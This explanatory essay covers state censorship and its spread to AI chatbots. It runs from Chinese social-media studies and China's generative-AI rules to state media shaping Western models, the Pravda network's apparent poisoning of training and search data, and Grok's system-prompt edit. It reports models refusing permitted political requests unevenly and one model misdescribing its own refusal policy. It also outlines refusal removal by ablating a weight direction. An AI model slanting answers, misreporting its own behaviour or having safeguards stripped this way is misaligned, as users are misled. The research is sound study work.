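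Censors deleted posts about collective action whether the writer supported the government or attacked it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a false rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation caused a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province. The rush had nothing to do with the state, but censors removed much of the discussion about it. On one local site they also deleted every post in support of Chen Fei, an environmental activist whom the central government backed, probably because he had a record of organising people. The main exceptions to this focus on collective action were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they tried to remove at all times.

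The censors seem to have targeted any post about a protest, not just calls to join one, although the censorship is commonly summarised as a ban on such calls. King and colleagues point out that this broader rule is easier to apply, since two censors may disagree about whether a post will bring people into the streets but will usually agree on whether it mentions the protest. News of a protest can also be enough to encourage others to join, as Granovetter's model would predict.

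### An experiment with planted posts

The first study could not include posts that software had blocked before publication. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, therefore wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 sites between April and July 2013. Each account posted about two current events, one that involved collective action and one that did not. The researchers randomly assigned each account to support the government on the first event and criticise it on the second, or the reverse. They used the same keywords in the posts they compared.

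Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made no clear difference for 11 of the 12 events. Posts criticizing top leaders stayed up, as did posts about Tibet and Xinjiang that did not concern a collective action event.

Automatic review affected more posts than the researchers had expected. Two-thirds of the sites used it. It held back 40% of the posts the researchers planted, and 63% of those (about a quarter of all the planted posts) never appeared. But the software was bad at identifying the posts the censors cared about, and it held back posts in favour of the government slightly more often than posts against it. Human censors then corrected many of its mistakes.

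To see how censorship worked from the inside, King and colleagues set up a Chinese social media site and asked their software supplier how to censor it. The supplier's staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From that ratio, the researchers estimated that companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors nationwide.

King and colleagues argue that leaders tolerate criticism because they find it useful. If residents complain online about a corrupt mayor, Beijing can replace him before their anger turns into a protest. These complaints would partly solve the problem Hayek identified, because they give the centre local knowledge that the mayor would rather hide. However, King and colleagues inferred this motive. They had no evidence that anyone in the government had drawn up the rule, which may have emerged from many separate decisions.

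### How far the finding holds

Neither study could measure criticism that people were too frightened to write. King and colleagues acknowledge that arrests and threats, and the self-censorship they cause, may be the most important things missing from their data. The category of collective action is also broad enough to include anything about a person who has organised protests, so the 2014 study counted posts about an album by the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. Someone could instead describe the deletion of those posts as an attack on a well-known critic.

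In *Who Not What*, Gallagher and Miller (2021) use leaked records from the social media site Weibo to argue that censors pay particular attention to users with large followings, whatever those users write about. This fits censors' concern with collective action, since influential users are better placed to start a protest, but it means that a celebrity may not have an ordinary person's freedom to complain.

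Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) challenge the original study more directly in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*. They reexamined the 2011 posts and argued that much of the surviving criticism was a response to government consultations, in which officials had invited the public to comment on proposed policies. Once they accounted for this, criticism was more likely to be censored than the original study suggested.

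The evidence is also old. The planted-post experiment ended on 4 July 2013. Over the next few months, police detained several popular bloggers, and China's highest court and prosecutors announced that a defamatory post could lead to prison if 5,000 people viewed it or 500 reposted it. King and colleagues noted in 2017 that censorship varies by platform, place and time. Their data strongly support the claim that censors gave priority to posts about collective action in 2011–13, but are much weaker evidence that Chinese citizens can criticise the government safely today.

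### Fabricated posts

The government also adds its own posts. Chinese internet users call the writers the "50-cent party", after a rumour that they earn half a yuan per post, and most observers assumed their job was to argue with critics. In 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 fabricated posts from these emails.

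Government offices had written more than 99% of these posts, and the emails contained no sign of payment per post. About 80% were what the study calls cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs or patriotic slogans. A random sample of 200 contained no arguments with critics. The posts came in bursts, some just after unrest. On the day of deadly riots in Xinjiang in 2013, the district office sent round an email about the violence at 5:30 p.m., and by 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi's "China Dream".

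King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people from events that might lead to protest. The timing supports this, but they could not measure whether readers were distracted.

To check whether other districts did the same, the researchers searched 100 other counties for accounts resembling the leaked ones and found that 64% of those accounts' posts were cheerleading. They also asked account holders, indirectly, whether they did this work. Among the suspected writers who replied, 59% said yes, close to the 57% among writers known from the leak. In a random sample of other users, 19% said yes.

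The study's best-known result is that the government fabricated about 448 million posts in 2013. King and colleagues calculated this in four steps:

1. The emails included 30,215 posts from one year. The researchers found 1,031 Weibo accounts in Zhanggong that published almost nothing else, only 202 of which appeared in the emails. They multiplied 30,215 by 1,031/202 to get about 154,000 posts for the district.
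2. Zhanggong had roughly 290,000 internet users, which gives 0.531 fabricated posts per user.
3. Applying that rate to Jiangxi province gives 10.65 million posts.
4. Dividing 10.65 million by Jiangxi's 14.68 million internet users gives 0.7255 posts per user. Multiplying this by China's 618 million users gives 448 million.

The third step assumes about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi to reach 10.65 million posts, but the fourth divides those posts among 14.68 million users. Using either figure in both steps would keep the rate at 0.531 and give a national estimate of about 328 million. The calculation also treats one district with an unusually rich revolutionary history as typical of the country, and it gives no margin of error. The result is best read as hundreds of millions of posts a year.

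Even that is a small share of the posts people see on commercial sites. The study estimates that 212 million of the 448 million posts appeared there, among about 80 billion in total, or roughly one in 380. The paper's figure of one in 178 is right only if all 448 million appeared on commercial sites. The posts would have to be well timed and well placed to distract many readers.

### Fear, friction and flooding

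Roberts, one of the three researchers, later divided censorship into three methods in her book *Censored*. Fear deters people with the threat of punishment. Friction makes information slower, more expensive or more difficult to reach, for example by blocking a website or moving a page down the search results. Flooding buries information under other material, as the Zhanggong posts seem to have done.

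Friction and flooding don't have to stop everyone to work. Roberts told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that most internet users are impatient, so a small difference in convenience can have a large effect on what they read. She explains in Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* that journalists and high-profile users are more determined, and that the government is more likely to use fear on them.

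Obvious censorship can also backfire because people realise there is something to find. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users who had never got around the firewall did so to keep their accounts. *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, a summary from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), reports that they soon moved from pictures of pop stars to banned political sites. Roberts considers this the main weakness of friction-based censorship, since people are willing to go to more trouble in a crisis.

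China Books Review's *Behind the Great Firewall* reports a researcher's finding that only 30% of Chinese internet users knew the firewall existed and 5% had ever got around it. These figures alone don't show whether the other 95% would have read uncensored news if it had been easy to get.

### Free access for Beijing students

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) describes an 18-month experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing that began in 2015. Some students received free software that bypassed the firewall, while a control group did not. The researchers could see which foreign sites the students with the software visited.

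Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students never used the software, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. Fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI that gives the sample as roughly 1,400.

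For four months, Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to visit foreign news sites, first with newsletters about them and then with quizzes that paid small rewards for knowing what the sites had reported. These students went from almost no time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, compared with an average of 12.9 minutes for American subscribers on the paper's site. The students kept reading after the rewards stopped, and about 23% of those newly exposed paid for access when the experiment ended.

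Their views changed as well. They knew more about events that Chinese media had censored, and their reported trust in the government was 21.3% lower than unexposed students'. They expected slower economic growth and were 64% more likely to plan graduate study abroad. Chen and Yang ranked all the students on a combined measure of knowledge, attitudes and plans. The median student who received both access and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

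This study is better evidence about belief than counts of deleted posts, because the researchers assigned students at random and followed the same people over time. It suggests that some students would have been less favourable to the government without censorship. But the students showed no greater willingness to protest. Many planned to leave China, which might suit a government that wants fewer critics at home.

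Chen and Yang think the students had mainly underestimated how useful foreign news would be. They doubt that fear had held the students back, since the students kept reading after the encouragement ended. But the research project's invitation to visit the site may have made it seem safer, so fear could still have played a part.

News of censored events did not spread widely among students. When a student who read foreign sites knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. In Chen and Yang's simulation, this spread was too weak to inform the whole student population, even if many more people had free access. If every student also received the encouragement, nearly everyone would eventually be informed, but the simulation leaves out the government's response.

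These results make the default source of information important. A student who will not open a free foreign news site is unlikely to look for a foreign chatbot to check a domestic one, especially if the domestic chatbot's answer is fluent and has no obvious gaps.

### China's rules for generative AI

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to systems that a company or laboratory uses only internally.

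Providers have to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The Measures also ban output such as text that incites subversion of state power, supports separatism, damages the country's image or undermines social stability. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

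The Measures treat the provider as the producer of what its model writes, so the reason King and colleagues gave for the government's tolerance of criticism on the web does not apply to chatbots. Beijing can learn what residents think from their complaints about a mayor. When a chatbot criticizes the mayor, Beijing learns only that a company has failed to control its product. The rules for chatbots therefore cover criticism as well as collective action.

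Concern about collective action still determines which services face the closest scrutiny. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC before it opens to the public. The company assesses its own model and sends the results to the provincial office with its keyword lists and test questions. Officials also question the model themselves, and the central CAC makes the final decision. A business that builds an app on a model already on file can usually complete a simpler local registration. The CAC had approved 346 services by the end of March 2025.

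A technical standard of February 2024, known as TC260-003, explains what the assessment should test:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training text | A sample from the source | No more than 5% illegal or harmful material, or the company must drop the source |
| Training text, read by people | 4,000 items | 98% or more free of problems in automated checks of a tenth of the text, and 96% or more in this manual check |
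| Answers to a broad set of questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last two tests limit opposite mistakes. With 300 questions in each, a model may answer at most 15 that it should refuse, and refuse at most 15 that it should answer. The questions it should answer have to include some about China's political system, history and national heroes. To pass, a developer therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers on some of the subjects where a mistake would be most serious, rather than to avoid politics altogether.

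These rules enforce an orthodoxy in the strict sense, because the state decides which claims are unacceptable and bars services that produce them from the market. They also apply at more points than the web rules did, since the tests cover pretraining text as well as the finished model and its filters.

Later rules built on this system. From September 2025, providers had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. A national standard based on TC260-003 took effect that November. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the first version to mention AI, and it calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks.

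### How Chinese models answer

Pan, another of the three researchers, has since studied chatbots. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. They took the subjects from posts China had censored, Wikipedia pages it had blocked individually, and human rights reports. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%.

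When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. It is hard to know whether a developer had trained the model to mislead people about Liu or had removed so much text about him that it guessed. Either way, the reader is misinformed, and there is no refusal to make them suspicious.

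Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. The software company Promptfoo reported in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* (2025) that DeepSeek's R1 model refused 85% of 1,360 English prompts. Promptfoo wrote the prompts to provoke refusals, and some asked for help organising political activity. The 85% figure measures how consistently R1 refused on those subjects, but it can't be compared with Pan and Xu's 36%. On subjects that matter less to Beijing, DeepSeek may behave much like its American rivals. Mehmeti found that most of DeepSeek's answers about Kosovo and the Western Balkans were accurate, and that its answers were fairly stable when her team asked from six countries.

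The language of the question also matters, though not always as expected. Leonard Lin, a developer who tested Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2 in 2024, found that it refused far fewer sensitive questions in Chinese than in English. In Chinese, it often gave the official position instead. Counting only refusals would therefore make the model look less censored in Chinese.

In a 2025 evaluation, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it used for comparison. CAISI has an obvious interest in unfavourable results for a foreign competitor, and its test depends on American judgments about which narratives are misleading. A model can also repeat these narratives without being deliberately trained to, because it can pick up official phrasing from Chinese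 state text on the web. Western models' training data includes such text too.

These audits show what the models suppress and promote, but none measured what users believed after reading the answers. The best evidence about belief still comes from experiments like Chen and Yang's.

### Filters in the service and training in the weights

Early users of DeepSeek's app could watch it begin an answer about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, then delete the answer and suggest another subject. The model had evidently produced text that a separate output filter rejected.

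In January 2025, *Wired* reporter Zeyi Yang compared DeepSeek's app with R1 running on an outside company's servers and on his own computer, which was possible because R1 is an open-weight model. The app visibly deleted some of its answers. The other versions did not, but they still refused to answer or gave slanted answers on some subjects, which suggests that this behavior came from the model's training.

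People with technical skills can change this behaviour too. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about China. The company identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages. Perplexity reported that, in its own test, the new version answered sensitive questions without losing its ability in mathematics and reasoning.

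A cheaper method works on refusals alone. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded a model's internal activity on requests it refused and on requests it answered, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a pattern that the model relies on to refuse, and removing it from the weights makes refusals rare. Lin tried this on Qwen 2 and found that the altered model answered most of the questions it had refused, but some of its answers still followed the official line. Facts that a developer left out of pretraining are harder still to restore, because someone has to supply them.

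Open weights therefore give outsiders a way around Chinese control. The Index of Prohibited Books left no such option, since nobody could restore a censored book without an uncensored copy. But the benefit goes mainly to developers and to people outside China. Under TC260-003, a company that uses another company's model to serve the Chinese public must choose one that has completed the filing process, so it could not lawfully offer R1 1776. A student in Beijing could download the model, but Chen and Yang's results suggest that few would.

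### What control costs the state

The first drawback for the government is a loss of information. On the web, it could learn from the complaints its censors left up. A chatbot produces no public complaints, and a user who meets a refusal may stop asking. The provider's records of users' questions could fill part of the gap, but they would be least reliable on the subjects where users most feared surveillance.

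Chatbots are also harder to supervise than people, because a website's censor reviews posts that already exist, while a chatbot's developer has to anticipate answers to questions nobody has yet asked. In 2017, Tencent withdrew a chatbot called BabyQ after it told users that it did not love the Communist Party. Today's filters would easily catch such an answer, but users can reword a question in far more ways than a company can test. The standard partly allows for this by letting a model pass with up to 10% of its answers to the broad set of questions unacceptable.

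Political training may also damage a model unintentionally. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of its tests. When the prompt added that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, although the location was irrelevant to the task. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, sometimes after planning the program in full. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's online filter could not have been responsible. The company suspected a side effect of political training but did not prove this, and it benefits from publicity about insecure code.

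The *Financial Times* reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that one company in Hangzhou failed its first review without learning exactly why. It had to guess what to change, and the process took months. Vague rules like these push companies to censor more than the state requires, as King and colleagues observed on social media, where people avoid more when they don't know exactly what is forbidden. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so the filing system may leave the government with fewer providers to supervise.

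So far, these burdens look bearable. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, well after the rules came into force, and it performed close to the best American models of the time in mathematics and programming. Most customers for a coding assistant or a homework tutor never ask about Tiananmen, so a developer can satisfy the censors and still sell a useful product.

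## State influence on the answers of Western models

Western models such as GPT-4o and Claude learn from web text, and the Chinese government writes or edits a great deal of it. This gives Beijing a possible influence on their answers, even though its rules for domestic chatbots give it no direct control over them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang, Roberts and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) argues that state control of the press already affects how Western models answer political questions. The researchers accept that none of the paper's six linked studies is decisive by itself, and designed each to cover a weakness in another.

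### State news in the training text

Five of the studies concern China, where researchers can trace some government text to its source. Waight and colleagues call this text state-coordinated media, or news that a government scripts or curates. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". Some of the scripted articles appeared in commercial newspapers, where readers might not have recognised them as official.

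The team first looked for this text in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers use. Software scored the overlap between the five-word sequences in each pair of documents from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.2 or higher counted as a match. Two documents with 500 different sequences each would match if they shared 100. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

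About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the term. Documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer could not remove most of this text by blocking those sites.

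Waight and colleagues also report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio compares passages copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1, which is still large.

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose what they train on. The team therefore tested whether these companies' models had memorised state-coordinated text. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished this text from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced a near copy of the rest. Five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from elsewhere on the Chinese web.

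A model memorises only a small part of its training data, mostly passages that recur often, so these rates do not measure how much state text the models had seen. It is unlikely that the models were guessing the ends of stock slogans they had never seen, because the state phrases were, if anything, harder to predict than the ordinary ones.

### What scripted news does to a model

A model can reproduce a slogan without giving slanted answers. The ideal test of whether state text slants answers would be to train a large commercial model twice, with and without that text, but this would be extremely expensive and would require the developer's data. Waight and colleagues instead used Meta's open-weight Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, whose training text contained very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, unscripted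 news from the state-controlled press on similar topics and dates, and ordinary web text from CulturaX. Every version then went through the same English-language post-training.

GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's. A version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. The unscripted news covered similar events, so the government's wording seems to have had an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general.

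When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democratic country whose system reflected "people's democracy". The version trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents still answered that China was an autocracy.

The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not how much more favourable they became. In an article for Good Authority, the researchers advise caution because the experiment added the state text at the end of pretraining, and recent text tends to affect a model most. A commercial developer mixes state news with trillions of words from other sources. The experiment therefore shows that scripted news can slant a model's answers, but not how much it has slanted those of ChatGPT or Claude.

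### The same question in two languages

In the Llama experiment, scripted news changed the model's answers most in Chinese and in languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese, though it also affected English answers. This result suggested a way to test commercial models from outside. If state text has influenced a commercial model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

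Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China in both Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing the original language. The assistants chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

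The team then used AI models to judge a larger set of answers. The answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judged Anthropic's, so the judges may have shared the biases of the models they rated. But the estimates barely changed when the researchers used a sample of human ratings to correct the judges' errors.

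The researchers had written these questions themselves, so they repeated the test with 952 questions that real users had asked in ChatGPT conversations and on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a sample of the ChatGPT conversations, half of the political requests were for text such as school essays and work documents, and 30% were for information or opinions. Slanted answers may therefore also reach people who read an essay without knowing that a chatbot wrote it.

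Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China than English speakers do, whatever the Chinese government publishes. This probably explains some of the language gap, but two results suggest that it does not explain all of it. First, scripted news changed Llama's answers more than ordinary Chinese text did. Second, several commercial models were more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear difference for Britain or the United States. National pride would not explain more favourable answers about North Korea, but news that follows Beijing's foreign policy might.

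### Thirty-seven countries

China could still be an exception, so for their last study Waight and colleagues chose 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. The local press probably writes much of the political text in such a language, unlike in Spanish, which the media of many countries use. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index.

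In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the freest countries, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models were sometimes more critical in the national language. Critical journalism in free countries may therefore contribute to the pattern, along with propaganda in unfree ones.

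This result is only a correlation, because countries with a controlled press also differ from the others in ways that may affect the answers, such as being poorer or having less text online in their language. If a model has seen little independent writing in Turkmen, the reason could be censorship, low internet use or both. The researchers also asked about China and the United States in the same languages and found no similar trend, which rules out the possibility that some languages simply produce warmer answers. The country comparison shows that the pattern extends beyond China, but the evidence of a cause comes from the Chinese studies.

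### Why the influence was probably unintentional

Waight and colleagues believe that governments have influenced Western models without meaning to. The scripted articles in their collection date from 2012 to 2022, almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the government produced them to influence newspaper readers. State outlets also tend to leave their articles free to read, while many independent newspapers put theirs behind paywalls, and *The New York Times* has sued to keep AI companies from using its articles without payment. Developers looking for large amounts of cheap text therefore collect a good deal of state news.

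The same process can spread harmless material. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules, the researchers found signs that text from public health agencies also influences models' answers.

Strictly speaking, the Western models have a bias. Beijing enforces an orthodoxy on Chinese newspapers, and the models pick up some of its wording, but these studies contain no evidence that anyone penalises OpenAI or Anthropic for answers that depart from it.

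### Newer models

The researchers ran their original tests between November 2023 and early 2025 on models that the companies have since replaced. The project's website reports results from repeating several of the tests on newer models. *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports the same relationship with press freedom across the 37 countries.

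The old and new effect sizes are not directly comparable, because the newer tests mostly use a panel of six AI judges and they leave out any question that a model refused in either language. Leaving these questions out matters most for models that refuse often, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 23.8% of the questions in the model audit.

According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer models also complete more of the state phrases than older ones. Some of the increase may come from changes in the test. The newer models could write answers four times as long, and the revised scoring counts a match anywhere in the answer, so a longer answer has more chances to match. These changes do not easily explain why the models still complete state phrases more often than ordinary phrases.

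### The Oversight Board's test

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) separately tested whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. Every request was in English, so language cannot explain the results. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content. It is funded by Meta through a trust, but reports that Meta had no part in the research.

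In March 2026 the Board sent seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The test covered five restrictive jurisdictions, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The Board used an Australian internet address because Australia was not in the test and its law protects criticism of the authorities.

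The requests fell into three groups:

- **Critical material:** a protest flyer and a satirical limerick.
- **Opinions:** yes-or-no answers on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest against them.
- **Violence:** an argument that violence against the target was justified, and a limerick that depicted or endorsed it.

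Each request named one of four targets per jurisdiction, such as the president or the ruling party, and the Board repeated it five times. Excluding technical failures, this gave 13,524 answers.

On average, the models refused to produce critical material in 14% of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of requests about restrictive ones. These averages cover only the flyers and the non-violent limericks. The models refused 41% of opinion requests for both groups of countries, and more than 90% of the requests that involved violence. The Board gives separate figures for critical material for eight of the ten models:

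| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The two Google models behaved very differently, although their training text probably overlapped a lot. Post-training may therefore matter more here than for the language gap.

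Most models refused flyers more often than limericks. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Some of its refusals included the claim that it did not produce such material about any political leader, which its other answers contradict. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of what caused it.

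Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, which has strong protections for free speech, compared with an average of 7.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Learning to follow local law would not explain this difference. Beijing's claim to the island may have made Taiwan a sensitive subject in the training text or in developers' safety rules, though the Board did not test either possibility.

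When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting governments in permissive jurisdictions than in restrictive ones, so they were not simply repeating official praise. But they were also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments. The model's written reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those answers, compared with 12% of similar answers about permissive jurisdictions. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government, and usually cited human rights, yet it sometimes answered that there was no good reason to protest against the same governments.

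A model that criticises a government but will not help write a flyer could suit that government if its main concern is preventing collective action, as King and colleagues found in China. Such a model does little to change beliefs but makes joint action slightly harder. The effect is probably small at present, because an organiser can write her own flyer or ask Grok 4 Fast.

The Board says it cannot establish what causes these refusals. They could result from biased training text, post-training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. For example, a developer that trains a model to avoid putting people in danger may unintentionally teach it to refuse requests for flyers about countries that jail protesters. A private government request could lead to the same refusals. The Board wants companies to publish government requests that affect their models' output, which would help outsiders tell these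 cases apart.

Osmonbekov (2026), in a *Fortune* article about both studies, reports that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. The test is limited because the Board chose the ten jurisdictions by hand. The Board also reached the models through interfaces for software developers, so the companies' consumer chatbots may refuse more or less often.

### Text planted for AI systems

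If ordinary propaganda can influence models by accident, a government might try to influence them on purpose. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. But The Decoder reports that one of the sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

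The network publishes so much for so few readers that it may be meant for another audience. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots, a tactic the group called "LLM grooming". Its researchers were careful about motive, writing only of "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

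In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that it had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and that they repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues dispute this figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, used obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and mixed answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

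In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts from Manchester and Bern, running each prompt four times on each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to narrow questions about stories that mainstream media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources, more than successful manipulation.

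The two explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests. Some of the prompts concerned claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia that appeared only in Pravda stories. Reputable newspapers have little reason to cover an invented event, so whoever invents one also creates the data void. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create such voids artificially, and Lawfare describes how false stories repeated across fringe sites can exploit them. The low rates in the Manchester and Bern test are good evidence against widespread contamination of chatbot answers but weaker evidence against the planting of a few obscure claims, though few users are likely to ask about those.

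Neither test shows that Pravda articles entered a model's pretraining data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy states this as fact, but a false answer could equally come from a page that the chatbot's search tool found. Both tests date from early 2025, and developers have since changed their models and search tools, so today's rates could be higher or lower.

### Control without ownership

A government that can only supply text has much less control than one that regulates the developer. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, R1 gave the answer more favourable to China on 99% of questions, in English as well as Chinese. *Model Audit* found only a small gap between the two languages for the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, because its English answers already strongly favour Beijing.

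Text alone tilts answers most strongly in the government's own language, and it doesn't let officials remove a claim from every answer. These studies measured answers without following the users who read them, so they don't show how much anyone's beliefs changed. Other experiments, however, have found that AI systems can be persuasive.

The government can affect the models of several competing companies with one body of propaganda, because many developers collect text from the same public web. This resembles the economies of scale in Edmond's model, except that the government does not have to bribe or threaten anyone. Someone who asks about Xi Jinping in Chinese gains little protection by switching from ChatGPT to Claude, because both models' answers may draw on the same source. Users who know English would be better protected by asking again in English.

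Developers can reduce the effect by choosing training text more carefully or correcting answers in post-training. They could also have a model translate each question into English before answering, but Waight and colleagues warn that this would remove the visible difference between languages without removing state influence. The researchers expect it to be strongest in languages that have little training text and are spoken mostly in one country. Those languages often have few speakers, so companies have less commercial reason to look for the problem and may employ few people who could recognise it.

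## Grok and Grokipedia as a case of control by an owner

A chatbot's owner can have its instructions changed overnight, while a government that can influence the chatbot only by publishing text has to wait for developers to collect that text and train on it. Elon Musk controls the social network X, formerly Twitter, and xAI, the company behind Grok. He has publicly complained about Grok's political answers and promised to fix them. Several of the resulting changes went wrong in public, so Grok is probably the best-documented case of an owner influencing a chatbot.

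### The prompt changes of February and May 2025

In February 2025, X users discovered that a change to Grok's system prompt had stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI soon reversed the change and blamed a former OpenAI employee who, it said, had not yet absorbed the company's culture. Of the known changes to Grok, this one comes closest to an orthodoxy in the strict sense, because someone at the company decided that a particular claim must not appear.

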